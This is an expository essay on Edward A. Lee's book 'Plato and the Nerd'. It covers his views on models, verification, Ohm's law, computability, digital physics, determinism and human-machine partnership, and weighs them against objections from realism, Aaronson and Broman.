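# Edward A. Lee's "Plato and the Nerd" and its view of the partnership between humans and technology

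## Edward A. Lee and his account of models

*Plato and the Nerd: The Creative Partnership of Humans and Technology* is a book on the philosophy of engineering by the American computer scientist and electrical engineer Edward Ashford Lee. MIT Press published it in 2017. Lee argues that people invent models rather than discover them, that engineering is creative work, that nature is probably not a digital computation, and that humans and machines are more likely to complement each other than to compete.

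Lee, born in Puerto Rico in 1957, studied computer science and engineering at Yale, worked on data communication at Bell Labs from 1979 to 1982, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. There he led the Ptolemy Project, which produced open-source software for designing systems by first building and simulating models of them. Much of his research concerns cyber-physical systems, in which computers and physical processes act on each other, as in a car's brakes or a pacemaker. He had written several textbooks before *Plato and the Nerd*, his first book for a general audience.

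Lee's title comes from a section heading in the prologue to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*. Taleb uses "Platonicity" to mean "the desire to cut reality into crisp shapes", and he blames it for specialization that blinds people to rare, extreme events. On the website for *Plato and the Nerd*, Lee extends the complaint to engineers, whose specialties become slow-moving cultures without their noticing. The title also contrasts Plato's view that people discover ideal forms that exist independently of them with Lee's view that the nerd creates knowledge and is "subjective and even quirky" about it.

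On the home page of *Plato and the Nerd*, Lee says he wrote the book for "literate technologists and numerate humanists". He added guideposts for readers who would rather skip the mathematics. The book has two halves, according to the table of contents on its Barnes & Noble page. "Yang", the first six chapters, covers what engineers can build, from semiconductors through logic gates and programming languages to the cloud. "Yin" covers the limits of what software can compute, what formal systems can prove, and how far anyone can predict the physical world.

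### The Kopetz Principle

Both halves rest on an account of models that is older than the book. In a 2015 paper, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee distinguished the thing modelled, the model and the modelling paradigm, which engineers tend to confuse. When engineers model a weight on a spring, the weight and the spring are the thing modelled, which Lee elsewhere calls the target. The model is a differential equation, m·d²x/dt² = −k·x, where x is how far the weight has moved from rest, m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. The modelling paradigm is calculus, which gives the equation its meaning. Lee treats a computer program the same way. The program is the model, the electrical machine that runs it is the target, and the theory of step-by-step programs is the paradigm. In the book he gives "paradigm" the wider sense that the historian of science Thomas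 Kuhn gave it in 1962, a framework that the people in a field share and often no longer notice.

Lee's Kopetz Principle holds that many of the predictive properties people assert about systems, such as determinism (allowing exactly one behaviour for given inputs), timeliness and reliability, are properties of a model and not of the system as built. An engineer who says "the system is stable", for example, has usually shown something about an equation that models the system. People can make definite statements about the model and infer from them what the built system will do, but the inference is only as good as the model's fidelity, which "is always approximate". Lee named the principle after Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing at the Technical University of Vienna, from whom he learned it. He stated it in a 2012 talk, "Verifying Real-Time Software is Not Reasonable (Today)",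 quoted by the historian of computing Edgar Daylight, who blogs as egdaylight. In lecture slides, Lee (2018) added safety to the list of properties.

A proof that the program in a brake controller is correct starts from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. It might conclude that the program computes the right braking force for every pedal position and wheel speed. To conclude that the car will brake properly, an engineer must also assume that the chip in the car behaves as the rules of the language prescribe, which no proof about the text can establish. The chip's operation is a physical process, which *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (Lee, 2016) calls "electrons sloshing around in silicon". It takes time, uses energy and fails if the chip is submerged in seawater.

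How much the extra premise matters depends on the property at stake. For plain logic, it is nearly always safe. Lee stresses that chips perform the same logical function billions of times a second, for years, without a flaw, although overheating, a power cut or a stray alpha particle that flips a bit can still break the match between chip and model. Timing is different because the rules of a language such as C don't specify duration. Under those rules, a run that delivers the right braking force after five seconds is as correct as one that delivers it after five milliseconds. The model omits the property the driver cares about, which is a different problem from representing it slightly inaccurately.

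In *Time for High-Confidence Software Systems*, Lee (2011) illustrated this point with the Boeing 777. It was Boeing's first airliner with software between the pilot and the control surfaces, and the company had to buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production, plus many more years of maintenance. Lee concluded that the software did not specify the behaviour Boeing had validated and certified. Ordinary obsolescence might explain part of the stockpile, but if the program alone had determined the behaviour, Boeing could have used any later chip that could run it.

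Verification is still useful despite these limits, and Lee never dismissed it. A proof rules out a large class of mistakes, and a clear model lets engineers recognize a fault when one occurs. Lee responded to the limits by changing the hardware. His PRET project designed processors with repeatable timing, so that a programmer could write a deadline into the model and expect the machine to meet it.

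In the 2015 paper Lee went further, suggesting that arguably *any* definitive statement about a system concerns a model. That seems too strong, since "The brakes failed on Tuesday" is a definitive statement about the brakes themselves. The 2012 wording, qualified by "many" and "(predictive)", is easier to defend, because people derive their claims about every future run of a machine from some description of it.

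Daylight documents that others had made related points well before Lee. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof connects a program only to a model of the world. James Fetzer, in a 1988 article on program verification, denied that mathematics could guarantee what a physical machine will do. Peter Naur, a Danish winner of the Turing Award, told Daylight in an interview that descriptions are never true, only "more or less adequate". Edsger Dijkstra had famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. The software engineer Michael Jackson applied the remark to formal reasoning, Dijkstra's own favoured method, writing that where a computer controls the material world, it too can show the presence of error "but never its absence". David Parnas complained in 2012 that most published proofs of programs are proofs about models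 that omit the features of computers that cause many of the bugs. Lee's main contribution was the detailed work on time and physics behind his warning.

### Ohm's law as an invention

In the book, Lee extends the separation of model and target from machines to the laws of nature. One of his students quotes the argument of the second chapter, "Inventing Laws of Nature", in reading notes (wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 2*). Lee's first example is the equation x² + y² + z² = r², which describes the surface of a perfect sphere of radius r. No actual ball satisfies it exactly, but people still find it useful. Lee claims the same of the laws of physics. The resistor in Ohm's law and the inductor in Faraday's law, v = L·di/dt, are ideal objects. Lee concludes that Ohm's law is a human construction and not a fundamental truth about nature, because "no physical object in the world obeys it". He values such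 constructions for their usefulness, an idea he takes from the statistician George Box, who held that all models are wrong but some are useful.

Kuhn gives the argument some support. According to a passage that wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 1*, copies from the book, scientists do not abandon a theory merely because evidence counts against it, but only when they have another to replace it. They are therefore always choosing between human constructions. In the same passage, however, scientists compare both paradigms "with nature and with each other", which gives nature a larger role in the choice than an account of pure invention would allow.

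Lee relies most on the example of Ohm's law, i = v/R, where i is the current through a resistor, v is the voltage across it, and R is its resistance. Some invented but reasonable figures make the example easier to judge. Suppose someone applies 5 volts to a resistor and measures 0.050 amperes. Then R is 100 ohms, and at 10 volts the current should be 0.100 amperes. But current heats a resistor, and heat usually changes its resistance a little, so the meter might show 0.099. If the same person tested a lamp, its filament would heat up far more.

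| Device | R from the first reading | Predicted current at 10 V | Measured current at 10 V | R recalculated at 10 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | 5 V / 0.050 A = 100 Ω | 0.100 A | 0.099 A | 101 Ω |
| Lamp | 1 V / 1 A = 1 Ω | 10 A | 5 A | 2 Ω |

With R held fixed, the law is slightly wrong for the resistor and badly wrong for the lamp. Recalculating R from each new measurement, as in the last column, makes the law true of both devices, and it would make it true of any other conductor, because R then just means v divided by i. No measurement could contradict the equation, and Lee calls the law in this form a tautology. In neither form is the law a discovery about the world.

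The dilemma leaves out how people use the law. They measure R once and then rely on it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Physics for Doofuses*, defines resistance as voltage divided by current, just as the tautology does, and still finds a physical assumption in Ohm's law. Textbooks teach that the resistances of two appliances in series add up. That rule works with resistances measured beforehand only if each stays much the same when the current through it changes, and Aaronson points out that this does not always hold. The third and fourth columns of the table test whether it does. The resistor passes to within one per cent, and the lamp fails by a factor of two. Many devices fail worse. Physics Forums' *Learn Why Ohm's Law Is Not a Law* shows the curve of a tunnel diode, which is far from a straight line. Ohm's law is roughly true of some things under some conditions, and people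 had to find out which, so it is neither empty nor simply false.

The history of Ohm's law also supports this view. Hackaday (2021) recounts that Georg Ohm, a schoolteacher in Cologne, first published the law in an incorrect form and had to correct it. Nuts & Volts (2026) quotes him warning readers that he was still doing "more exact experiments" to confirm the form of the function. Lee can accept this, since an inventor's first design may also fail, but Ohm's first formula failed because of how the current behaved, which Ohm did not invent.

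### The realist objection

Philosophers have debated this question for decades under the name of scientific realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines realism as the view that our best theories give true or approximately true descriptions of a world that does not depend on our minds, including the parts nobody can see. The main argument for realism is that it explains the success of science, which Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 would be a miracle on any other philosophy. If engineers can design a circuit on paper with Ohm's law and have it work, the simplest explanation is that the law is at least close to the truth.

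Lee's central premise does not count against this position, because realists already accept it. Most of them grant that even the best theories are probably false, strictly speaking, which is why they qualify their claims with "approximately". The philosopher Zoe Drayson also argues in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories* that if a theory needs only one accurate model to be true, it can be true even when most of its models are inaccurate.

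Realists can also explain why this particular law works. Electrons in a resistor dart about at high speed and keep colliding with its atoms. Between collisions the voltage pushes them along, which gives them a slow average drift, and the current is the charge that this drift carries past a given point each second. The engineer Neil Cotter derives Ohm's law along these lines. In the simplest version the result is

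i = (n·q²·t·A / m·d) · v

where n is the number of free electrons per unit of volume, q and m are the charge and mass of an electron, t is the average time between collisions, A is the cross-section of the resistor and d its length. The bracket contains only properties of the resistor, and R is one divided by the bracket. The formula even accounts for the missing milliampere in the table. Heat makes the electrons move faster, so they collide more often; t falls and R rises. It would be odd for a merely convenient fiction to come with an explanation of its own errors.

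Lee could reply that the drifting electrons are also a model, and he would be right, since physicists have replaced that picture with a quantum one. But the proportional relationship between voltage and current remained unchanged. Structural realists would expect this, because they recommend believing in the structure that theories describe rather than in their account of what things are made of.

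He could also borrow from Bas van Fraassen, the best-known modern critic of realism. *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* explains that, for van Fraassen, a theory need only be "empirically adequate", meaning that its predictions about observable things are true. The success of our theories is then no more surprising than the fitness of living animals, because unsuccessful theories were discarded just as unfit animals died out. This explains why the surviving theories are good ones, but not why Ohm's law in particular works, which the formula above does explain.

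Another reply is statistical. Imagine a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a positive result means only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. On this argument, a theory's success is like a positive result, and nobody can say how likely a successful theory is to be approximately true without knowing how common such theories are to begin with. This is a real difficulty for Putnam's argument about science as a whole, but it weakens the case for Ohm's law much less, because that case rests on evidence about resistors.

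The best reply uses Lee's own vocabulary. He writes that both scientists and engineers assume a target "operating within some regime of applicability of the model" (p. 42, quoted by Daylight). So Lee can say that Ohm's law is useful because it is faithful within a regime, such as metal at a steady temperature, and that calling it "true" adds nothing an engineer could use. This reply is a reconstruction, since Lee introduced these terms to explain how people use models, not to answer Putnam. But fidelity is a relation between the model and the world, and a realist will object that fidelity within a regime is just what "approximately true" was supposed to mean.

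A point Lee makes about collisions separates the two positions. When two hard objects collide, they deform, heat up slightly and send sound waves through the material. An engineer can model all of this or treat the objects as perfectly rigid, which they are not. Lee reports in the 2015 paper that the rigid model may predict as well as the detailed one, or better, because nobody knows the detailed model's parameters precisely enough. Lee is therefore right to distinguish a model's usefulness from its closeness to the truth.

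They are not completely separate, though. The crude model would be worthless if it gave the wrong momentum. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, holds that models are falsehoods and that some of what they leave out ought to be left out, but that the regularities they reveal "are real and informative". On this view, Lee is right that people made up the ideal resistor, but the steady proportion between voltage and current in a piece of wire existed independently of Ohm, and he could have got it wrong.

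## The limits of software, formal systems and prediction

Lee begins his argument about the limits of software by showing that the set of programs is countable, meaning that every program can be given a numbered place in a list. Each program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, so an endless list that puts shorter strings before longer ones would include them all. Lee compares programs with decision functions, which assign an answer, 0 for no or 1 for yes, to every whole number. The question "Is n prime?" defines one such function. In other decision functions, the answers follow no rule.

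Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that nobody can list the decision functions in the same way. We can label the programs that always answer 0 or 1 as P1, P2 and so on, and write each program's answers in its own row. The answers below are invented.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
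| P4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The function C reverses each answer on the diagonal. It differs from P1 on input 1, from P2 on input 2, and so on down the list, so no program computes it. If C is added to the list, the same construction produces another missing function. According to wannj's notes, *[P&N] Chapter 8*, Lee concludes that the decision functions are therefore uncountable and that programs compute almost none of them.

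The table does not provide a way to compute C, because a program would first have to pick out, from all possible programs, the ones that always give an answer, and no program can do that. The best-known problem of this kind is the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could determine this for any program that receives its own text as input. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on the text of a program and does the opposite of what H reports, running for ever if H reports that the program stops and stopping otherwise. When D receives its own text, whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means that no single program can solve it for all programs, although people can solve it for many individual ones.

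The loss is smaller than the counting argument suggests. Any written definition is also a finite string, so the definable functions are countable too, and nearly all the functions that no program can compute are ones nobody could define. On a finite set of inputs, a program can compute any decision function by storing the answers. The halting problem is a more serious limit because programmers would like to know whether a program will finish.

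Lee replies that a function can be useful even if nobody can describe it. His example in chapter 9 is an ideal balloon that turns a diameter into a circumference, multiplying by π without producing any digits (wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 9*). A program can supply any digit of π on request but never all of them. But the ideal balloon is a model in Lee's own sense, and a real rubber balloon would multiply by π less accurately than a cheap calculator.

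### Gödel's theorem and self-reference

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a similar limit on proof. A formal system is a language with fixed rules of proof that a machine could check. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel showed that no consistent system can be complete if it is rich enough to express the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. He constructed a sentence that amounts to "There is no proof for this sentence." A proof of it would make it false, so if the system proves only true sentences, this one is true but has no proof in the system.

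Lee is mainly interested in how the sentence refers to itself. He cites Stephen Hawking, who suggested in 2002 that physics might be incomplete for a similar reason, since physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. In chapter 11 Lee extends the idea to intelligence. People have to use intelligence to understand intelligence, so a similar incompleteness may keep them from ever fully understanding it (wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 11* (2018)). This is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem applies to systems with fixed rules of proof, and nobody has shown that the study of the mind is one. Self-reference is also often harmless. For example, a compiler can translate its own source code.

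Lee also points to an exception that seems to favour continuous quantities. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that a theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is complete, consistent and decidable. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, Gödel's limit does not apply to this theory because its language is too weak to express "x is a whole number". Without a formula for that, nobody can construct Gödel's sentence in that language. A program can settle every question in a decidable theory, so Tarski's result is not evidence that computers cannot handle the continuum.

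### Whether nature is digital

Digital physics is the claim that everything in the physical world is a digital computation. If it were true, a program could do anything that nature can. On the home page of Plato and the Nerd, Lee calls the evidence for it "weak" and its likelihood "remote". He also argues that no experiment could refute it.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of Lee's opponents, doubts that real numbers are physically real. He borrows an example from Émile Borel, who imagined a single number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits answer every yes-or-no question that has an answer. Lee replies, in Plato and the Nerd's *Are Real Numbers Real?* (2017), that we could never read such a number, but that this does not disprove its existence. He relies on Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem about communication through noise, which he takes to imply that a noisy observation conveys only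 a finite number of bits.

Engineers often see Shannon's result written as C = B·log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the number of bits per second that a channel of bandwidth B can carry when the signal has power S and the noise has power N. The book uses a more general formula, C = H(X) − H(X|Y), according to wannj's *[P&N] Chapter 7* (2017). X is the quantity of interest and Y is the reading. H(X), which Shannon called entropy, is the uncertainty about X before the reading, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after it. If X is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w, H(X) is log₂ w.

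In Lee's example from the audiobook's companion document, x lies between −4 and 4. The width is 8, so the entropy H(X) is log₂ 8 = 3. An instrument reads 1.5, which leaves x between 1 and 2. The width is now 1, so H(X|Y) = log₂ 1 = 0, and the reading has supplied 3 bits, enough to pick out one of eight equal intervals. An instrument twice as precise would leave a width of ½ and an entropy of −1, so it would supply 4 bits. Each doubling of precision adds one bit, and only an instrument with no error would supply infinitely many.

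Lee argues that digital physics is untestable. Every measurement is noisy, so any series of experiments produces a finite record of bits, and for any such record there is a program that can generate it. A defender of digital physics can therefore attribute any observation to a digital process, perhaps one with steps too fine for the instruments to detect. Lee follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and concludes that people can accept digital physics only on faith.

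This argument works against the general claim but not every version of it. A theory that puts space on a grid of a stated size makes predictions that experiments can contradict. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that a grid of bits would not reproduce the symmetries of special relativity. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson disagrees with her about the related idea that the universe is a simulation. He in effect sides with Lee, since he would blame that idea "for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". But a finite record fits a continuous world as well as a discrete one, so the claim that nature is continuous is no easier to test.

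That raises a difficulty for Lee's other claim, that digital physics is improbable. In chapter 11 he sides with the Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, against the frequentists, who treat it as how often something happens in repeated trials. He imagines a coin that has already landed under a cup. Lifting the cup repeatedly always reveals the same face, so a frequentist seems forced to put the probability of heads at 0 or 1, while a Bayesian can still say one half. Under Bayes' rule, however, an observation changes a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If digital and continuous worlds can account equally well for everything people observe, then observations never change anyone's belief about which is real, and Lee's judgment that the probability is "remote" is just the opinion he started with.

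His first reason for that opinion is that models that use a continuum tend to explain the world more simply, which is a fair point in their favour. He also asks why nature would be limited to the smallest kind of infinite set, but the size of a set does not determine how probable its members are. Every atom has a whole number of protons, even though the whole numbers are a vanishingly small part of the real numbers.

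Physics also supplies some positive evidence for a finite world. In the early 1980s Jacob Bekenstein, who was studying black holes, found a limit on how much information a region of space can hold if it contains a finite amount of matter, as he explained to the mathematics magazine Plus. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, the limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħ·c·ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A kilogram of matter within a radius of ten centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The physicist Paul Davies, in the magazine's *high fidelity*, infers from limits of this kind that the universe is digital.

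Lee answers that such arguments confuse two kinds of entropy. The entropy of a quantity is a number of bits if the quantity has separate possible values, but not if it is continuous. If x in his example is a length with a range of 8 metres, H(X) is 3. Measuring the same length in centimetres makes the range 800 wide and raises H(X) to about 9.6. H(X|Y) rises by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 3 bits. A finite entropy for a continuous quantity therefore does not mean that finitely many bits could specify it.

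Lee is right about the distinction, but it does not refute the bound. Aaronson states the limit in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits: perhaps 10⁶⁹ for each square metre of a region's surface, and about 10¹²² for the whole observable universe. These figures reflect how many states an observer could in principle tell apart, and they do not vary with the choice of units. Lee could make a better reply from the fact that the state of even one qubit depends on continuously varying numbers, although measuring it yields only one bit. A region can therefore hold finite information without being digital.

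Aaronson then asks people who think that no computer could simulate the universe, even in principle, whether they believe someone could build a device to solve the halting problem. If they don't, he asks how the universe avoids being computational. Lee does not have to choose, because he denies only that nature *is* a computation, and not that a computer could imitate it closely. In chapter 9, he argues that anyone who equates emulating a thing in "arbitrarily fine detail" with achieving it must also hold that the fractions do not differ meaningfully from the continuum. Mathematically he is right, since fractions can come as close to √2 as anyone likes without ever equalling it. But his own use of Shannon implies that nobody could observe the difference he insists on, because no noisy instrument could distinguish √2 from a close enough fraction.

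### Determinism and the three balls

In the early 1800s, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position and velocity of every particle, and so could calculate the entire past and future. Quantum mechanics seems to rule out this "demon", because nobody can know a particle's exact position and velocity together, and atoms decay at random. Hawking replied that scientists rescued determinism by "redefining what is meant by a complete knowledge of the universe". The wave function, which gives the probabilities of different results, evolves deterministically. According to wannj's *[P&N] Chapter 10* (2018), Lee thinks people probably can't answer whether the world is deterministic. Under his Kopetz Principle, determinism is a property of models, and people can at least find out which models have it.

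In his 2016 slides, Lee endorses David Wolpert's 2008 proof against the demon, which uses Cantor's diagonal method. The proof relies on the demon having to exist inside the world it predicts. As a simplified example, suppose the demon must announce whether a lamp will be on at noon, and someone has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever it announces. The demon will be wrong even though the wiring is deterministic, so the example rules out the predictor but not determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* likewise holds that, for finite agents inside the world, determinism and predictability have no logical connection.

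Chaos also separates them, because small errors grow very fast in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every second, a mistake of a thousandth of a millimetre in the starting position grows to about a metre in twenty seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten seconds. Each doubling uses up one bit of the measurement's information, so the 3-bit reading in Lee's example would be worthless after three doublings.

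Lee's most original claim in this part of the book is that determinism is incomplete. He argued for it in a 2016 journal article, *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*. In a talk of the same title, he listed it among the limits that no modelling technique can overcome, along with chaos and the inability of computers to model a continuum. The fractions are incomplete in Lee's sense, which differs from Gödel's, because 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on come ever closer to one another, but the number they approach, √2, is not a fraction. Lee holds that a series of deterministic models can likewise approach a model that is not deterministic.

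His example is a collision of three balls. When two balls with masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂ collide without losing energy, their new velocities are

v₁′ = (v₁(m₁ − m₂) + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

v₂′ = (v₂(m₂ − m₁) + 2m₁v₁) / (m₁ + m₂)

Now put three balls on a line, with masses 1, 2 and 1. The outer balls approach the resting middle ball from either side at speed 1. The numbers serve only as an illustration. Broman (2017), in *Hybrid Simulation Safety*, used the same masses and speeds, whereas Lee (2014), in *Constructive Models of Discrete and Continuous Physical Phenomena*, used masses of 0.2, 1 and 5 kilograms. If the left ball arrives slightly early, the formulas give these velocities, with movement to the right counted as positive:

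| | Left ball | Middle ball | Right ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After left and middle collide | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| After middle and right collide | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.22 |
| After middle catches up with left | −0.48 | −0.37 | 1.22 |

If the right ball arrives early, the result is the mirror image, −1.22, 0.37 and 0.48. As the head start shrinks to a hundredth of a second, then a thousandth, and so on, each model is still deterministic and the prediction does not change. But whichever ball is ahead, the models approach the same situation, in which both balls arrive at once. The formulas cover only two balls at a time, so they don't determine which pair to treat first in that situation, and the two orders give different results.

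Symmetry suggests a third result, in which the outer balls bounce back at speed 1 and the middle ball stays still. Conservation of momentum and energy permits this result, but it also permits infinitely many others, because it gives only two equations for three unknown velocities. A modeller could make the model deterministic by adding a rule that selects the symmetrical result. The collision would be no more predictable, because the left ball would still leave at 0.48, 1 or 1.22 depending on a difference in timing too small to measure.

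Another way out is to drop instantaneous collisions and model how the balls compress. Any model this detailed has unknown parameters, and Lee points out in his slides that modeling the balls as springs gives a deterministic but chaotic model. Engineers must therefore choose between a simple model that allows several outcomes and a complicated one whose single outcome they cannot calculate reliably. Lee usually prefers the simple model.

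Broman objects that Lee conflates the determinism of a model with that of a simulation. When he simulated the three balls in OpenModelica, the program gave the same wrong answer every time, in which the middle ball moved off to one side and two balls passed through each other. Swapping the order of two equations in the file sent the middle ball the other way. Broman calls this accidental determinism, and he proposes that a simulator should stop or ask for instructions when the model does not determine what happens next. His criticism supports Lee's practical warning, because a user who saw only one run would never suspect that the model allowed other outcomes.

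The scope of the result is less clear. In a passage that Broman quotes, Lee wrote that it would "probably be wise to assume" incompleteness in frameworks that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. The abstract of Lee's *Determinism* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that nondeterminism is inescapable in any system of models rich enough to include Newton's laws. The example of the three balls supports the more cautious claim, because the problem comes from treating collisions as instantaneous. Lee thinks engineers can avoid the problem in computing, where they write the rules themselves. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), his draft book *Deterministic Concurrency* attributes nondeterminism among concurrent programs to modelling choices.

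### Whether the mind is software

Lee applies the same ideas to the human mind, which he doubts is software. In the FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he argues that the belief that cognition resembles computation is likely wrong. In chapter 9 of the book, he reasons that a computer could do everything the brain does only if computers can process information in every possible way or the brain is limited to functions that programs can compute. The counting argument rules out the first possibility, and he sees no reason to believe the second.

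But proving that programs have a limit does not show that brains lack it. Nobody has found a person who can solve the halting problem for every program. Shannon's theorem also applies to the brain. If the signals between nerve cells are noisy, each cell passes only finite information to the next, and the brain could not use the infinite digits of a continuous quantity even if it contained one. Chaos does not help Lee's argument much either. A digital emulation would soon diverge from the brain it copied, but so would a second biological brain that began in almost the same state.

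Lee does not claim to have proved that the mind is not digital. In his 2017 post he writes that there is "no evidence that the cognitive world is formal and countable", and that the digital hypothesis about the mind is untestable unless someone can measure a mind without noise. He then suggests that a continuum in the brain would explain, among other things, why children do not inherit their parents' minds, since DNA can pass on only what finitely many bits can encode. But a finite mind could also be too large for DNA to encode. The human genome holds roughly six billion bits, far too few to list the something like a hundred trillion connections between a brain's cells. Digital information is not always passed on either, as when a new laptop arrives without the files from the old one.

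The other fact is that people can grasp the idea of a continuum, despite the paradoxes that arise when they try to name all the real numbers. But mathematicians reason about the continuum in finite proofs made of symbols, and Tarski's decision procedure, which Lee cites, lets a program do some of this reasoning.

Lee argues that nobody can measure consciousness from outside, so a machine that passed the Turing test by conversing like a person would not show that it was conscious. He appeals to John Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Lee is right about the test, and it follows that nothing a machine does could refute him. But as wannj acknowledges in notes on chapter 9, the test cannot show that a human being is conscious either. Lee's argument gives us reason to distrust the test, but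 not to conclude that software could never be conscious.

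## Engineering as creative work and the partnership with machines

Lee's view that people invent models leads him to contrast scientists with engineers. A scientist makes a model to understand a target that already exists, while an engineer "constructs targets to emulate the properties of a model", as quoted in wannj's *[P&N] Chapter 2*. They respond differently when the model and target disagree. Astronomers look for a mistake in the model if a planet strays from its predicted orbit, whereas a manufacturer throws away a chip that adds 1 and 1 and gets 3.

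Many people do both jobs. A chip designer needs a scientist's model of silicon to learn how to make silicon behave like a switch. But somebody first had to decide that it should, and Lee counts such decisions as creative work.

### From transistor to programming language

Computers suit Lee's argument because engineers have stacked many such models on top of one another. The bottom layer is the transistor, a piece of silicon in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. The current can take any value within a range, and the designer of an audio amplifier uses that range. The designer of a digital chip uses only the two extremes, treating the transistor as a switch that is either on or off.

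In the usual design, four of these switches make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Someone who works with gates can forget about voltages. In return, that person can combine NAND gates to compute any function of a fixed number of bits. Adding two one-digit binary numbers, a and b, takes five gates, or twenty transistors. If n stands for NAND(a, b), the two digits of the answer are

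sum = NAND(NAND(a, n), NAND(b, n))

carry = NAND(n, n)

When a and b are both 1, n is 0, the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The carry followed by the sum digit gives 10, which is two in binary.

A processor combines longer adders with memory and a clock. Its designers decide how many additions to run at once and in what order, and they hide those decisions behind an instruction set, the list of commands that the processor can execute. Two chips with different circuits can share an instruction set, so a program can run on chips made long after the one it was written on. A programming language hides the instructions as well, which leaves the programmer to choose what the addition is for. When the programmer writes "total = price + tax", a compiler selects the commands and decides where to store the numbers.

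According to wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 12*, Lee holds that layers of paradigms help people manage complicated systems by limiting their choices. Plenty of freedom remains at the top layer. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible programs of just 1,000 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those programs are useless, and finding a good one takes imagination. The layers can also hide important details. The running time of a brake controller's program matters greatly to the driver, but it is lost somewhere between the processor and the language.

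### Why people are the bottleneck

According to the book's description in Middle Tennessee State University's library catalogue, human imagination, rather than physics, now seems to limit progress. In the last chapter, Lee attributes this to the human brain, which he calls "really quite limited". People forget, read slowly and make mistakes in arithmetic, so they specialize, and the specialties split until experts in one can't use the insights of another. New paradigms also require people to unlearn old ones, which Lee thinks is often harder than learning. Even a computer mouse seems intuitive only to people who have already learned to use it. Lee retells a scene from *Star Trek* in which an engineer from the future tries to talk to a 1980s computer and, when someone hands him the mouse, speaks into it.

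Engineers have the same trouble with their own tools. Lee says they seldom choose a paradigm, because they absorb one from teachers who may not know the alternatives. They then build models with whatever paradigm they have, which he suggests may explain why so many projects fail.

The claim fits software much better than it fits machines that handle physical objects. On the FUTURES Podcast in 2020, Lee himself described robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and folded towels very slowly. Their designers could easily imagine a faster robot, so imagination was not what limited the robots' speed.

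### Partners that differ in kind

Lee's argument about partnership also starts from people's weaknesses. Computers are fast and accurate where people are not, but a string of bits means nothing until somebody interprets it. In chapter 9 he argues that computers are powerful because people can interpret the same bits in many ways (wannj, in *[P&N] Chapter 9*). A machine that only copied a human mind would waste this advantage.

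Lee makes the point more harshly in the book's preface than on its website. In the preface, quoted in wannj's *[P&N] Preface*, he calls the goal of reproducing human cognitive functions in computers "misguided" and "unlikely to succeed", and adds that it "vastly underestimates the potential of computers". The website's summary, which Barnes & Noble repeats in the third person, keeps only the last of these charges. It omits both the judgment that the goal is misguided and the prediction, which events can refute, that it is unlikely to succeed. The preface also states as a fact that complementarity "dominates" over competition, while the website calls it "more likely".

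That prediction depends on Lee's doubt that the mind is digital software. But this doubt is not enough to show that people and computers will complement each other, because two things can differ in kind and still compete. An excavator works very differently from a man with a shovel, but it still replaced him. Lee would also have to show that people will keep doing something valuable that computers do worse.

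Lee bases his view of the partnership on mutual dependence. Computers and software need people as "midwives" to reproduce, he writes in chapter 9, and people need computers to run finance, commerce and transport. He calls this process coevolution, and on the human side he means mostly changes in culture rather than DNA. Technology has some effect on DNA through fertility and infant mortality, but it has a far larger effect on culture, which Lee considers as much a part of human identity as biology. Clothing, for example, began as protection and became a sign of social standing.

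Lee compares today's technology with the bacteria in the human gut. People and these bacteria depend on each other, but one partner is enormously more complex than the other. On the podcast he pointed out that someone who kills too many of the bacteria with antibiotics can die, and predicted that switching off every computer would kill more people than the coronavirus. He regards ransomware and the harm that social media does to children as illnesses within the symbiosis, and thinks people should treat them that way rather than as attacks by an alien species.

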